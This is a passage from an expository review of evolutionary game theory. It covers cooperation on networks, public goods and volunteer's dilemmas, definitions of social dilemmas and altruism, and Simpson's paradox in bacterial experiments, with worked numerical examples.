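| Stag hunt | Cooperators die out if T − S exceeds 1 | Some cooperators survive beyond this limit | Cooperators win where the types coexisted with shuffled links |
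| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperators die out | The types coexist over a wider range | Cooperators survive at more negative values of S |

Half the population cooperates at the start, so the limit in the stag hunt is the condition for two equally common types, T − S < R − P. Networks in which some individuals have more partners than others relax this limit.

Fear was a greater obstacle to cooperation than greed on the scale-free networks. This may be partly because, in the star, a defecting leaf receives T from a cooperating hub only once, while the hub receives S from every defecting leaf. Raising T therefore adds little to a leaf's payoff, but lowering S can greatly reduce the hub's.

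### Adding or averaging

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, challenge the view that uneven networks generally favour cooperation. They compared grids with scale-free networks, using both added and averaged payoffs. With added payoffs, scale-free networks had more cooperators, except in games where cooperation wins anyway. With averaged payoffs, the advantage was much weaker, and for some values of T and S the scale-free networks had fewer cooperators than the grid.

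They explain that averaging payoffs makes individuals play different games depending on their position. In a star with n leaves, a cooperating hub gives b to each leaf, but this lowers the hub's average payoff by only c/n per leaf. A cooperating leaf bears the full cost c and raises the hub's average by only b/n. Cooperation therefore produces a large benefit relative to its cost when the hub cooperates, but a very small one when a leaf does, and leaves make up almost the whole population.

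The 2013 preprint of the paper gives exact conditions for a star under weak selection, when a random individual compares itself with a random neighbour and may copy it. In a large star, selection favours cooperation over defection if

T − S < 2(R − P) with added payoffs, and

T − S < ½(R − P) with averaged payoffs.

In the donation game, the first condition means b > 3c, and no benefit is large enough to satisfy the second. For the five games with R = 4 and P = 1, the defector's lead must be below 6 with added payoffs, so cooperation is favoured in all of them. With averaged payoffs it must be below 1.5, so cooperation is favoured only in the prisoner's delight and harmony. A well-mixed population of four individuals has the same limit of 1.5.

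Both conditions follow from comparing the hub with a leaf of the other type. Without selection, and with a single mutant starting in a random place, a hub in such a comparison shares its type with two thirds of the leaves on average. A cooperating hub therefore averages ⅔R + ⅓S and a defecting hub ⅔P + ⅓T. A defecting leaf beside a cooperating hub earns T, and a cooperating leaf beside a defecting hub earns S. Adding up the cooperators' advantage in the two comparisons gives

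⅔(R − P) − ⅓(T − S) − (T − S),

which is positive if T − S is less than half of R − P. The last term is the leaves' contribution. A leaf's only partner is also its only rival, so the defector's lead counts in full. With added payoffs, the hub's income is n times as large, and in a large star the leaves' term becomes negligible. What remains is ⅔(R − P) − ⅓(T − S), which gives the other condition.

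### Who holds the hub

A mutant's chance of taking over also depends on where it starts. When individuals compare themselves with a random neighbour, a neutral mutant at the hub of a star with n leaves takes over with probability 1/2, and one at a particular leaf with probability 1/(2n). The hub's advantage depends on the update rule. In a row of three individuals, the middle one is the parent in two thirds of replacements under death-birth updating, but under birth-death updating its neighbours' offspring replace it in two thirds of them.

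Maciejewski and colleagues point out that mutants may not arise in random places, because those that come from copying errors appear where copying happens. In a star of cooperators with added payoffs, the hub is so successful that leaves nearly always copy it and it hardly ever copies them. With 100 leaves and a selection strength of 0.1, fewer than one defecting mutant in a million arises at the hub. In a star of defectors with P = 0, everyone earns the same, and individuals copy only half the time. A large star of cooperators therefore produces up to twice as many mutants as a star of defectors, but almost all of them start on a leaf, which is a poor position. Because comparing fixation probabilities is then not enough, Maciejewski and colleagues multiply each one by the rate at which the mutants arise.

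Well-placed individuals can also preserve the effects of the starting population. In further simulations, Maciejewski and colleagues let games and strategy updates happen at random times. Individuals accumulated payoffs until they copied someone, which reset their total to zero. Those who had played many games had high totals, so they rarely copied anyone and their totals kept growing. On scale-free networks these individuals were the hubs, but some individuals on grids also built up high totals by chance. When games were much more frequent than updates, a small, almost unchanging group influenced everyone else, and its initial strategies had lasting effects. Scale-free networks and grids then supported about the same amount of cooperation. Scale-free networks supported clearly more when updates were more frequent, and did best with about three updates per game.

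Maciejewski and colleagues prefer to add up each player's payoffs when comparing networks, because everyone then plays the same game. But adding them assumes that a hub has time to play with all its partners. Averaging payoffs may be more realistic if a person with many contacts sees each of them less often.

### Why the zero point matters

Adding the same constant to every payoff has no effect on evolution in a large well-mixed population. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, prove that it can change the outcome when individuals have different numbers of partners and each individual's payoffs are summed over its partners. This contradicts Santos and colleagues, who state that such a constant does not affect their update rule, and Maciejewski and colleagues, who treat P = 0 as a harmless convention.

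Adding a constant β to every payoff raises the total payoff of an individual with k partners by βk. The difference between the totals of two individuals with k₁ and k₂ partners therefore changes by β(k₁ − k₂), which alters the chance that one copies the other. On a regular network, everyone has the same number of partners, so the difference does not change.

In the harmony game with R = 4, S = 3, T = 2 and P = 1, subtracting a constant from every payoff can reverse which strategy spreads when players compare total payoffs. Suppose the hub of a star defects and its five leaves cooperate. The hub's total is 10 and each leaf earns 3, so the leaves copy the hub and defection spreads. Subtracting 2 from every payoff reduces the hub's total to 0 and each leaf's to 1, so the hub copies a leaf. With averaged payoffs, the hub copies a leaf in both games, because it averages 2 and each leaf averages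 3 in the original, and these become 0 and 1 in the altered game.

Luthi and colleagues simulated the snowdrift game on networks of 4,900 individuals with an average of four links. When they subtracted 1 from all payoffs, scale-free networks had less cooperation than grids. When they added 1, scale-free networks did little better than random networks, and the results varied widely between runs.

They suggest subtracting from every payoff the amount a player could guarantee itself whatever its partner did, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and S in the snowdrift game. Uneven networks still increased cooperation under this rule, though in the prisoner's dilemma by less than with added payoffs. Santos and colleagues set P = 0, which already meets the rule in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so the objection mainly affects their results for the snowdrift game.

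The rule makes results consistent, but it does not establish where zero should be. When payoffs are added up, the constant represents what a partner is worth however either player behaves. Setting P = 0 assumes that one more defecting partner neither helps nor harms a defector. If each encounter takes time or carries a risk of disease, P may be negative, and hubs are worse off in a population of defectors. If company is valuable in itself, hubs do well whatever their strategy. Maciejewski and colleagues' finding that cooperators produce more mutants also depends on this choice, because with a positive P the hub of a star of defectors would be ahead as well.

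Under weak selection, the constant does not affect which strategy is more common on average, because it cancels out when the σ rule compares R with P and S with T.

### A threshold for any network

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact condition for cooperation on any network under weak selection. The main result assumes averaged payoffs and death-birth updating, and also covers networks in which some links are stronger than others.

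The method traces each individual's strategy back to the neighbour it was inherited from, then to the neighbour that one inherited it from, and so on. This path is a random walk on the network, and two individuals have a common ancestor where their walks meet. The longer the walks take to meet on average, the less likely the two individuals are to share a strategy.

Let tₙ be the average meeting time for two individuals at the ends of a random walk of n steps. The starting point of this walk is random, with better-connected individuals more likely in proportion to their links. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with individuals two steps away. Its extra cost compared with such a rival is proportional to t₂. Its extra benefit is proportional to t₃ − t₁, because its own partners are one step away from it and the rival's partners are three steps away. If t₃ is greater than t₁,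 selection favours cooperation when

b/c > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

A computer can find the meeting times by solving a set of linear equations, which can be done by hand for small networks. For four individuals in a row, t₁ is 2.52, t₂ is 1.52 and t₃ is 2.90, so b/c has to exceed 1.52/(2.90 − 2.52) = 4. On large regular networks, the formula gives the familiar condition b/c > k. In simulations of networks with 100 individuals, the formula remained accurate when cooperation reduced fitness by 2.5%.

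If t₃ equals t₁, as on a star, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. When a leaf dies, the hub, its only neighbour, fills the place without competition. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it, but they all received the same help from the hub, so the only difference between cooperating and defecting leaves is the cost of cooperating.

Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the threshold to 2.5. Each hub can now compete for the other's place. Since a hub fills every gap among its own leaves, a cooperating hub tends to be surrounded by cooperators, and it earns more than the leaves of a defecting hub. If the hubs of many large stars are all linked to one another, the threshold falls to 1.5, although individuals have two partners on average.

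Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. Cooperation was possible on 71% of them, always with a threshold above the average number of partners. If t₃ is less than t₁, selection can instead favour spite. Two networks can have different thresholds even if they have the same number of individuals with each number of partners.

Cooperation did best where individuals had strong ties to particular partners. In a large population where everyone has four partners, the threshold is 4 if all links are equally strong. It falls to 1.7 if one of each individual's links is nine times as strong as each of the others, so that those two partners meet and replace each other more often.

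Allen and colleagues derive corresponding formulas for added payoffs and for birth-death updating. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) also covers added payoffs and notes that switching between the two ways of counting payoffs leaves the neutral process unchanged. The pattern of ancestry therefore stays the same, and only the comparison of payoffs changes. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the method to populations in which the game itself can change. It calculates the critical ratio from random walks that trace two or three lines of descent together.

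### When cooperation spreads and most people lose

A threshold for b/c shows when selection favours cooperation, but not who benefits from it. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, study individuals who pay to produce something for their neighbours. They distinguish several kinds of goods, which are equivalent on regular networks apart from a rescaling of b and c:

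| Kind of good | A producer with k neighbours pays | Each neighbour receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | kc | b | Giving blood to each person who needs it |
| Divided | c | b/k | Splitting one blood donation among them |
| Open | c | b | Cleaning a park |

Separate goods amount to a donation game in which payoffs are added together. When individuals compare themselves with a neighbour or update by death-birth or imitation, selection favours producers of these goods only if b > c, in which case everyone is better off when all produce than when nobody does.

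For divided goods, selection can favour producers even if b < c, when production lowers the population's total payoff. One example is a star of 500 individuals with b = 0.1 and c = 1. If all produce, the hub receives 0.1 from each leaf and earns 48.9 after subtracting its own cost. Each leaf receives almost nothing and loses nearly 1. The total payoff is −450, compared with 0 if nobody produces. Yet with rare mutations and the most favourable strength of selection, the population spends about 64% of its time in the state where everyone produces.

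The hub's income explains why production is easier to establish than to remove. In a population of non-producers, the hub earns nothing, so little prevents it from copying a producing leaf by chance. Once the hub and at least 11 leaves produce, the hub earns more than anyone else, and the remaining leaves tend to copy it. In a population of producers with one non-producing leaf, the hub earns 48.8 and is very unlikely to copy that leaf.

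This behaviour helps others at a cost, but by the usual definitions it is not cooperation in a social dilemma, because the population does worse when everyone produces than when no one does. It shows that a behaviour's success under selection is no evidence that it benefits the population, since selection can spread not only defection but also costly help that leaves nearly everyone worse off.

Even when production raises total wealth, many individuals may lose. McAvoy and colleagues modelled imitation updating on a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers. Selection favours producers of divided goods when b/c exceeds 2.57. At that ratio, universal production increases total wealth but leaves 75 scientists worse off than if nobody produced. Everyone benefits only when b/c reaches 34. Selection favours producers of separate goods only above a higher ratio, 7.21, but no one is worse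 off when they take over. Average payoff is a reasonable measure of welfare when everyone has the same prospects, but it can hide such losses when positions are permanent.

Redistribution helps the losers but makes production harder to sustain. If producers put a share θ of the benefit into a pool that the whole population divides equally, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is multiplied by 1/(1 − θ). In a star of 100 individuals with b = 2 and c = 1, the leaves have a net gain only if θ is at least about one half, and a θ of one half doubles the critical ratio.

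Repeated encounters lower the threshold, but they do not remove the inequality. If tit-for-tat players take over, they all produce in every round and get the same payoffs as unconditional producers would. Reciprocity can therefore spread harmful production under a wider range of conditions. McAvoy and colleagues identify a requirement that rules this out: in each linked pair of producers, each must receive at least as much from the other as it gives up to help the other. Universal production then leaves nobody with a negative payoff, and tit-for-tat is favoured over constant defection on any network if further encounters are likely enough. Separate goods with b > c always meet this requirement. Divided goods on a star fail to meet it if b/n < c, because a leaf then gives up more to help the hub than it gets back.

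## Games in groups of fixed size

Many social dilemmas involve more than two people. For example, anyone in a village can help clean the well, and everyone drinks from it. A player's payoff depends on how many of the others cooperate, so a table of four payoffs cannot describe the game.

For a group of n players, Peña and Nöldeke write C_k for a cooperator's payoff and D_k for a defector's payoff when k of the other n − 1 players cooperate. With two players, C_1, C_0, D_1 and D_0 are the familiar R, S, T and P. The earlier conditions become:

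| Condition | Two players | n players |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection | R > P | C_(n−1) > D_0 |
| Partner preference | R > S and T > P | C_k and D_k never fall as k rises |
| Loss in mixed groups | T > S | D_k > C_(k−1) |
| Temptation to switch | T > R or P > S | D_k > C_k for at least one k |

In a group with k cooperators, each defector has k cooperating co-players and each cooperator has k − 1. The condition for loss in mixed groups therefore compares the payoffs D_k and C_(k−1). The condition for temptation compares D_k with C_k, because a player who switches strategy keeps the same co-players. These conditions assume that every group has the same size n; *Generalized Social Dilemmas* adapts them to groups of varying size.

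The conditions again differ between papers. Like *Strategically influencing an uncertain future*, *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014) requires a loss in every mixed group but does not require a temptation to switch. *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher‐order networks* requires both in three-player games, with a temptation at every k. The loss condition is then redundant, because partner preference means C_k ≥ C_(k−1), so D_k > C_k implies D_k > C_(k−1).

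Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, cite Dawes's 1980 article for the condition that cooperators lose to defectors in mixed groups, while *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* cites it for a temptation to defect whatever the others do. Only the second reading of Dawes is accurate.

In a two-player game with partner preference, if a player ever gains by defecting, cooperators lose to defectors. In larger groups, if a player with k cooperating co-players gains by defecting, cooperators must lose in mixed groups with k or k + 1 cooperators, but they may win in others. One of Peña and Nöldeke's examples is an activity for six people that is worth 1 to each participant if at least four take part and nothing otherwise. Staying out is always worth 1/3. Participants do worse than those who stay out if three or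 fewer take part, and better if four or five do. They can do better because people who stay out receive none of the benefit.

### The linear public goods game

In the standard public goods game, each cooperator gives up K to make a contribution worth V, which all n players share equally. With k cooperators, a defector earns kV/n and a cooperator earns kV/n − K. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (2024) uses these payoffs and calls the game a prisoner's dilemma, but whether a player gains by defecting depends on V, K and n.

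The table shows the payoffs in a group of five when V = 10, so that each contribution gives every member 2.

| Cooperators in the group | Each defector earns | Each cooperator earns if K = 3 | Each cooperator earns if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | – | 7 | 9 |

In every row, defectors earn K more than the cooperators in their group, because both receive the same benefit and only cooperators have K deducted. Whether a defector gains by switching depends on the cooperators' payoff in the next row down, because switching adds a cooperator to the group. A defector in a group with two cooperators earns 4. If it switches, it becomes one of three cooperators, and its payoff falls to 3 if K = 3 but rises to 5 if K = 1.

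A cooperator who switches to defection saves K but loses its share of its own contribution, V/n, so its payoff changes by K − V/n. Switching is therefore beneficial only if K > V/n, here if K exceeds 2. As in two-player games, the gain from switching is smaller than the defectors' lead of K.

*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) describes the game by the ratio r = V/K and assumes that 1 < r < n. If r is below 1, a contribution costs more than it is worth to the whole group. If r is above n, a player always gains by cooperating. The paper counts neither case as a social dilemma. With K = 1, r is 10 and n is 5, so this game is not a social dilemma under that definition. It is one under the definition in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, because defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group.

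According to EvoLudo, a website with tutorials on Hauert's models, individuals should defect to maximise their profit because defectors outperform cooperators in every mixed group. The game with K = 1 is a counterexample, because a cooperator who switches to defecting ends up with less.

If a large population forms groups at random, cooperators and defectors have the same co-players on average. Cooperators then earn V/n − K more than defectors, however common cooperators are. They die out if K = 3 and take over if K = 1.

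### Weak and strong altruism

Biologists call an act strongly altruistic if it leaves the actor worse off than not acting (K > V/n), and weakly altruistic if the actor gains but every other group member gains more (K < V/n). When K = 1, for instance, a cooperator gains 1 from its own contribution and every other member gains 2. Hauert and colleagues trace the distinction to 1979 papers by Charlesworth and Wilson.

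Biologists disagree about whether weak altruism is altruism. Supporters of group selection tend to call a trait altruistic if it leaves its bearers less fit than others in their group but helps the group. Critics who prefer inclusive fitness theory reserve the word for traits that lower the bearer's absolute fitness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, biologists typically call a trait altruistic even when its cost is small and there is no net loss of fitness.

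In 2004, Benjamin Kerr, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Marcus Feldman compared three definitions of altruism. As Peña and Nöldeke explain, these also differ in whether the benefit must go to every other member individually, to the other members taken together, or to the whole group, including the altruist. In the linear game with five players and V = 10, each of the other four members gains 2, those four together gain 8, and the whole group gains 10 − K. All three gains are positive whether K is 1 or 3, so here the definitions can lead to different conclusions only because of the cost.

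In a large population with random groups, the absolute cost determines what evolves, and weak altruism needs no special explanation. But if five players with K = 1 are the entire population, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, their only competitors, and selection favours defection.

### Contributions that lose or gain value

In the linear game, the fifth contribution is worth as much as the first. In the model by Hauert and colleagues, the first cooperator adds V/n to the payoff of everyone in the group, the second adds wV/n, the third w²V/n, and so on. If w is below 1, the benefits are discounted. For example, the first yeast cell to release a digestive enzyme may save its group from starvation, but extra food is useless to cells that have had enough. If w is above 1, there is synergy, as when doubling the amount of enzyme more than doubles the speed of a reaction.

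Everyone still shares the benefit and each cooperator still pays K, so defectors lead by K in every mixed group. But a player with k cooperating co-players now gains w^kV/n − K by cooperating. In random groups, each co-player cooperates with probability x and multiplies the value of the player's own contribution by w if it does. Averaging over all possible groups gives

f_C − f_D = (V/n)(1 − x + wx)^(n−1) − K.

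This expression changes steadily in one direction as x rises, so it is enough to know its signs when cooperators are rare and when they are common. Hauert and colleagues illustrate the four possible outcomes with n = 5 and V = 10:

| K | w | Gain from cooperating when no one else does | Gain from cooperating when all the others do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 | −1 | −2.37 | Defection wins |
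| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | −0.37 | Cooperators settle at 64% |
| 1 | 4/3 | 1 | 5.32 | Cooperation wins |
| 3 | 4/3 | −1 | 3.32 | Cooperation wins from above 32% |

Cooperators trail defectors by 1 both where the two coexist and where cooperators replace defectors. They trail by 3 both where they always die out and where they can take over once they are common enough.

Knowing who does better in an encounter is therefore not enough to identify the game, which is a problem for field biologists. Hauert and colleagues give the example of sticklebacks, small fish that approach a predator in pairs to inspect it. A fish that hangs back does better than the partner it leaves in front. Experiments established that T > R > S, but not whether P is above or below S, so the game could be a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game. The evidence on yeast suggests a snowdrift game, because cells that did not make the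 enzyme had an advantage only when a substantial part of the population made it.

Hauert and colleagues also consider defectors that fight over the benefit, so that a defector's payoff is multiplied by u for every other defector in the group. Suppose three players share the benefit of each contribution, which is worth 3 and costs the contributor 1.1, with w = 1. Without fighting, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 0.1, and cooperation dies out. If u = 0.5, a defector grouped with one cooperator and one other defector gets half its usual payoff. Cooperating then raises a player's payoff by 0.4 if exactly one of the other two players cooperates, but still lowers it by 0.1 if neither or both do. Cooperators die out if they start below 11% of the population, but from any higher share they settle at 89%. They still earn less than the defectors in every mixed group.

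### A general test for a dilemma

With payoffs that rise and fall in more complicated ways, there can be up to n − 1 mixtures at which cooperators and defectors earn the same. Peña and Nöldeke analyse such games with the same division as in two-player games, between what a player gains by switching to cooperation and what its partners gain:

- The **private gain**, C_k − D_k, is the change in the player's own payoff.
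- The **external gain** is the change in the total payoff of the co-players. It equals k(C_k − C_(k−1)) + (n − 1 − k)(D_(k+1) − D_k), because k co-players cooperate and the rest defect.
- The **social gain** is the sum of the two.

In the linear game with n = 5, V = 10 and K = 3, the private gain is −1, the external gain is 8 and the social gain is 7. With K = 1, they are 1, 8 and 9.

The number of cooperating co-players varies from group to group, so selection depends on the average private gain, f_C − f_D, a function of x. An action is cooperative if it meets the n-player forms of the conditions R > P and partner preference. Peña and Nöldeke prove that a game with a cooperative action is a cooperative dilemma exactly when the average private gain is negative for some x, or equivalently, when full cooperation is not the only ESS.

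Often it is unnecessary to calculate the average. When cooperators are very rare, nearly everyone has k = 0, and when they are very common, nearly everyone has k = n − 1. A negative private gain at either end is enough to make the game a dilemma. A negative gain somewhere in between may not be, as Peña and Nöldeke show with a three-player game:

| Cooperating co-players | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Private gain |
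|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/4 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

Cooperators lose in both kinds of mixed group. A lone cooperator earns 1/2 and the two defectors beside it earn 5/4 each. Two cooperators earn 1 each and the defector beside them earns 3/2. There is also a temptation, since a player with exactly one cooperating co-player gains 1/4 by defecting. Yet the average private gain is

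(1 − x)² − ½x(1 − x) + ½x² = 1 − 2.5x + 2x²,

which never falls below 0.22. The tempting situation arises at most half the time, and cooperating pays enough in the others to make up for it. Cooperators therefore take over from any mixed starting point, and full cooperation also gives the highest average payoff.

The game counts as a cooperative dilemma under Nowak's definition but not under Peña and Nöldeke's. The second result depends on groups being drawn at random from a large, constantly mixing population. With the same payoffs, three neighbours who always play together and change their behaviour one at a time can get stuck with one cooperator and two defectors. The cooperator earns 1/2 and would get −1/2 by defecting, while each defector earns 5/4 and would get 1 by cooperating. Nobody gains by changing alone, although all three would earn 2 if they all cooperated.

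### One lead, three kinds of game

Peña and Nöldeke extend the names of the two-player games based on the sign of the private gain as k increases. In a prisoner's dilemma, the gain is never positive. In a snowdrift game it goes from positive to negative, and in a stag hunt from negative to positive. Some games fit none of these types. A public good that requires a minimum number of contributors can produce several types of game.

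Suppose six people each receive 1 if enough of them contribute, and contributing costs 1/7 whether or not the attempt succeeds. Contributing pays only if exactly one more contributor is needed. Solving for the equilibria gives:

| Contributors needed | Type of game | Stable shares of cooperators | Share with the highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (volunteer's dilemma) | Snowdrift | 32% | 53% |
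| 3 (teamwork dilemma) | Private gain is negative, then positive, then negative | 0% and 69% | 85% |
| 6 | Stag hunt | 0% and 100% | 100% |

In all three games, a defector's payoff exceeds that of the cooperators in its group by 1/7. In the teamwork dilemma, the population reaches 69% cooperators if it starts above about 15%. Below 15%, too few others contribute for one more contribution to make a difference. Above 69%, groups usually have enough contributors already.

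### Why there is never too much cooperation

In these examples, every stable share of cooperators is either the best one or too low. Peña and Nöldeke prove that this holds for every cooperative dilemma in random groups, and their proof relies on partner preference.

At a stable mixture, cooperators and defectors earn the same amount. With fewer cooperators, neither type would earn more, because both benefit from cooperating co-players, and at least one would earn less. The average payoff would fall, so the share of cooperators that maximises it cannot be below the stable share. The two shares cannot be equal either, because slightly more cooperation would still help the co-players, as in two-player games.

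Full defection is never the best outcome, since C_(n−1) > D_0. If full cooperation is stable, no other share of cooperators can be better. Cooperators earn the most when all their co-players cooperate, and defectors could not earn more than that even if all their co-players cooperated.

The proof requires that cooperation harm none of the co-players. Peña and Nöldeke test a weaker requirement, that cooperation never lowers the co-players' total payoff. In one of their three-player games, cooperators earn 0, 1 and 1.1 when zero, one and two of their co-players cooperate, while defectors earn 1, 2 and 1. Full defection and full cooperation are both stable. Everyone earns 1.1 under full cooperation, but the average payoff would be 1.15 if only 35% of players cooperated. There can be too much cooperation because a defector with one cooperating co-player loses 1 when the other co-player also cooperates.

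Assortment can produce too much cooperation even in games that meet the stricter requirement. As Peña and Nöldeke point out, cooperators always take over if they only share groups with one another. In the volunteer's dilemma above, all six members of every group would then volunteer, although one volunteer is enough. Their average payoff would be 0.86, compared with 0.91 if 53% volunteered in random groups.

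### Losing in every group and gaining overall

With assortment, some groups have many cooperators and others few. The share of cooperators can then fall within every group and still rise in the population as a whole.

For example, two groups of 100 individuals each play the linear public goods game with V = 5 and K = 1. One group has 80 cooperators and the other has 20. Each individual's number of offspring is 1 plus its payoff. A cooperator gets back only 0.05 of the 1 it contributes, so cooperating is strong altruism.

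| | Cooperators before | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 4 | 5 | 320 of 420 (76%) |
| Second group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1 | 2 | 20 of 180 (11%) |
| Both groups | 100 of 200 (50%) | 3.4 on average | 2.6 on average | 340 of 600 (57%) |

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The share of cooperators falls in both groups, but the group with more cooperators grows faster, so it makes up more of the total.

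How different do the groups have to be? Let F be the variance in the share of cooperators between groups, divided by x(1 − x), where x is their share in the whole population. F is 0 if all groups are alike and 1 if every group consists of a single type. For groups of equal size, the average number of offspring per cooperator minus the number per defector works out as

FV − K.

In the example, the variance is 0.09 and x(1 − x) is 0.25, so F is 0.36 and the difference is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. If a large population forms groups of n at random, F is 1/n and cooperators increase when V/n > K, which is the condition for weak altruism. Strong altruism therefore needs groups that differ more than they would by chance.

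The cost K, which is also the defectors' advantage within each group, always applies in full. Cooperators can overcome it only if members of different groups compete with one another. If both groups had to shrink back to 100 individuals, their cooperator shares of 76% and 11% would average 44%, and cooperators would have become less common overall.

The gain is also temporary unless new groups keep forming. If the two groups in the example continue to grow separately, the overall share of cooperators rises to 57%, 63% and 64% in the first three generations. By then the first group makes up nearly the whole population, so the declining share of cooperators inside it pulls the overall share down, to 45% by the sixth generation.

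### An experiment with bacteria

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced this reversal with two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers released a signalling molecule that switched on resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol in any cell it entered. Nonproducers responded to the molecule but did not make it. Producers also carried a fluorescent protein so the researchers could count them.

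In each of 21 trials, Chuang and colleagues prepared 12 cultures with between 0% and 100% producers. They first grew the cultures without the antibiotic chloramphenicol, then diluted them a hundredfold into a medium with 6.25 micrograms of it per millilitre and left them for 12 to 13 hours at 30 °C.

Nonproducers grew faster than producers within the mixed cultures, but cultures with more producers grew much larger. The correlation between the initial share of producers and the final size of the culture was 0.988. In 19 of the trials, the researchers then combined equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures. The overall share of producers had risen by 10.5 percentage points on average, although the share had not risen in any individual culture.

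These groups differed because the researchers had mixed them that way. To find out whether chance could create enough variation, Chuang and colleagues diluted a half-and-half mixture so strongly that only a few cells landed in each of 288 small wells. They let the cells multiply before exposing them to the antibiotic. Producers gained overall when the average number of founders was small enough. If all founders multiply equally, F is about 0.5 with an average of 2.4 founders per well and about 0.06 with 19.2. With few founders, each producer's descendants make up much of the well's population and so receive much of the benefit they produce.

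Chuang and colleagues then repeated the cycle, combining all the wells after each round and founding new groups from the mixture. With an average of two to three founders per well, the share of producers rose from 10% to over 95% in five rounds.

The experiment shows that repeated regrouping can reverse the direction of selection, but only under demanding conditions. Chuang and colleagues note that if the cultures grow to their maximum size before regrouping, one with 20% producers ends up about as large as one with 80%, and producers lose the advantage of belonging to faster-growing groups.

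*Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* reports a similar limit for a natural public good. *Pseudomonas putida* bacteria release a molecule that helps them take up scarce iron. Populations with more producers grew faster at first, which raised the overall share of producers. But additional molecules helped less as they accumulated, and gave no benefit once iron no longer limited growth, so the rise was temporary.

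It is uncertain whether wild bacteria often meet these conditions. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation*, a review of treatments that target bacterial cooperation, contrasts the artificial groups of *E. coli* with a study of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. That study examined, in place, small colonies of producers and nonproducers of an iron-gathering molecule and found no evidence of Simpson's paradox.

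## Groups of varying size and groups on networks

Hunting parties, work crews and bacterial colonies rarely have a fixed number of members, so Mark Broom, Karan Pattni and Jan Rychtář define social dilemmas for groups of any size in *Generalized Social Dilemmas* (2019). Their definition also has to specify whether existing members gain or lose when someone joins, a question that doesn't arise when group size is fixed.

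### When someone joins

Let C(c, d) be the payoff of a cooperator whose group contains c other cooperators and d defectors, and let D(c, d) be the payoff of a defector with the same co-players. Broom and colleagues treat three changes to the group differently:

| Change | Effect on the other members | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator replaces a defector | Never harmful | C(c + 1, d − 1) ≥ C(c, d) and D(c + 1, d − 1) ≥ D(c, d) |
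| A defector joins | Never helpful | C(c, d + 1) ≤ C(c, d) and D(c, d + 1) ≤ D(c, d) |
| A cooperator joins | Helpful, harmful or neither | None |

The first condition is partner preference, with ties allowed. Under the second, defectors are parasites that bring only costs. Cooperators may bring both costs and benefits, since they contribute something but also take a share.

For example, suppose one cooperator and four defectors share a contribution worth 4, and each further contribution is worth half as much as the one before. Everyone's share is 4/5 = 0.8. If a second cooperator joins and adds 2, the share rises to 6/6 = 1. A third adds 1 and leaves the share at 7/7 = 1. A fourth adds 0.5 and lowers it to 7.5/8 ≈ 0.94.

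Broom and colleagues take two kinds of temptation from Nowak's 2012 definition:

- Defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group: D(c, d − 1) > C(c − 1, d).
- A player gains by switching to defection: D(c, d) > C(c, d).

In the paper, a game is a strict social dilemma if the first inequality holds in every mixed group and the second in every group of two or more. It is a relaxed social dilemma if the inequalities hold only in some groups. As with groups of fixed size, partner preference makes the first inequality follow from the second, so a strict dilemma is one in which switching to defection always raises a player's payoff.

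### Public goods and commons

The games fall into two types, depending on the effect of an additional cooperator. In a commons dilemma, nobody benefits when a cooperator joins: C(c + 1, d) ≤ C(c, d) and D(c + 1, d) ≤ D(c, d). All other games are public goods dilemmas. A public goods dilemma is pure if an additional cooperator never harms anyone.

The volunteer's dilemma is a pure public goods dilemma. Everyone receives V if at least one member volunteers, and each volunteer loses K. The members do not divide the benefit, so adding a member, whether or not they volunteer, does not reduce what the others receive. If V exceeds K, the dilemma is relaxed, because a player gains by volunteering when nobody else does.

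In the hawk–dove game for groups, players compete for an existing resource of value V. Doves, the cooperators, share V equally if there are no hawks, and flee with nothing if there are any. Hawks fight, one of them wins V, and each of the others loses K. With V = 3 and K = 1, a dove alone earns 3, two doves earn 1.5 each and three earn 1 each. A single hawk among doves earns 3, while two hawks average 1 and three average 0.33. No player gains when another joins, so the game is a commons dilemma. Doves are cooperators only in comparison with hawks, because the truly cooperative act, as Broom and colleagues observe, would be to leave, and the game does not offer that choice.

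Some games fall between the two types. Suppose a group shares a fixed resource worth f contributions, plus whatever its cooperators add. Another cooperator then raises everyone's share exactly when the group has more than f defectors, so the game is a commons dilemma if groups are never large enough to contain that many.

### How small groups help cooperators

Broom and colleagues call the linear public goods game the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator with N co-players pays K and gets back V/(N + 1) of its contribution, so in random groups the advantage of cooperating is

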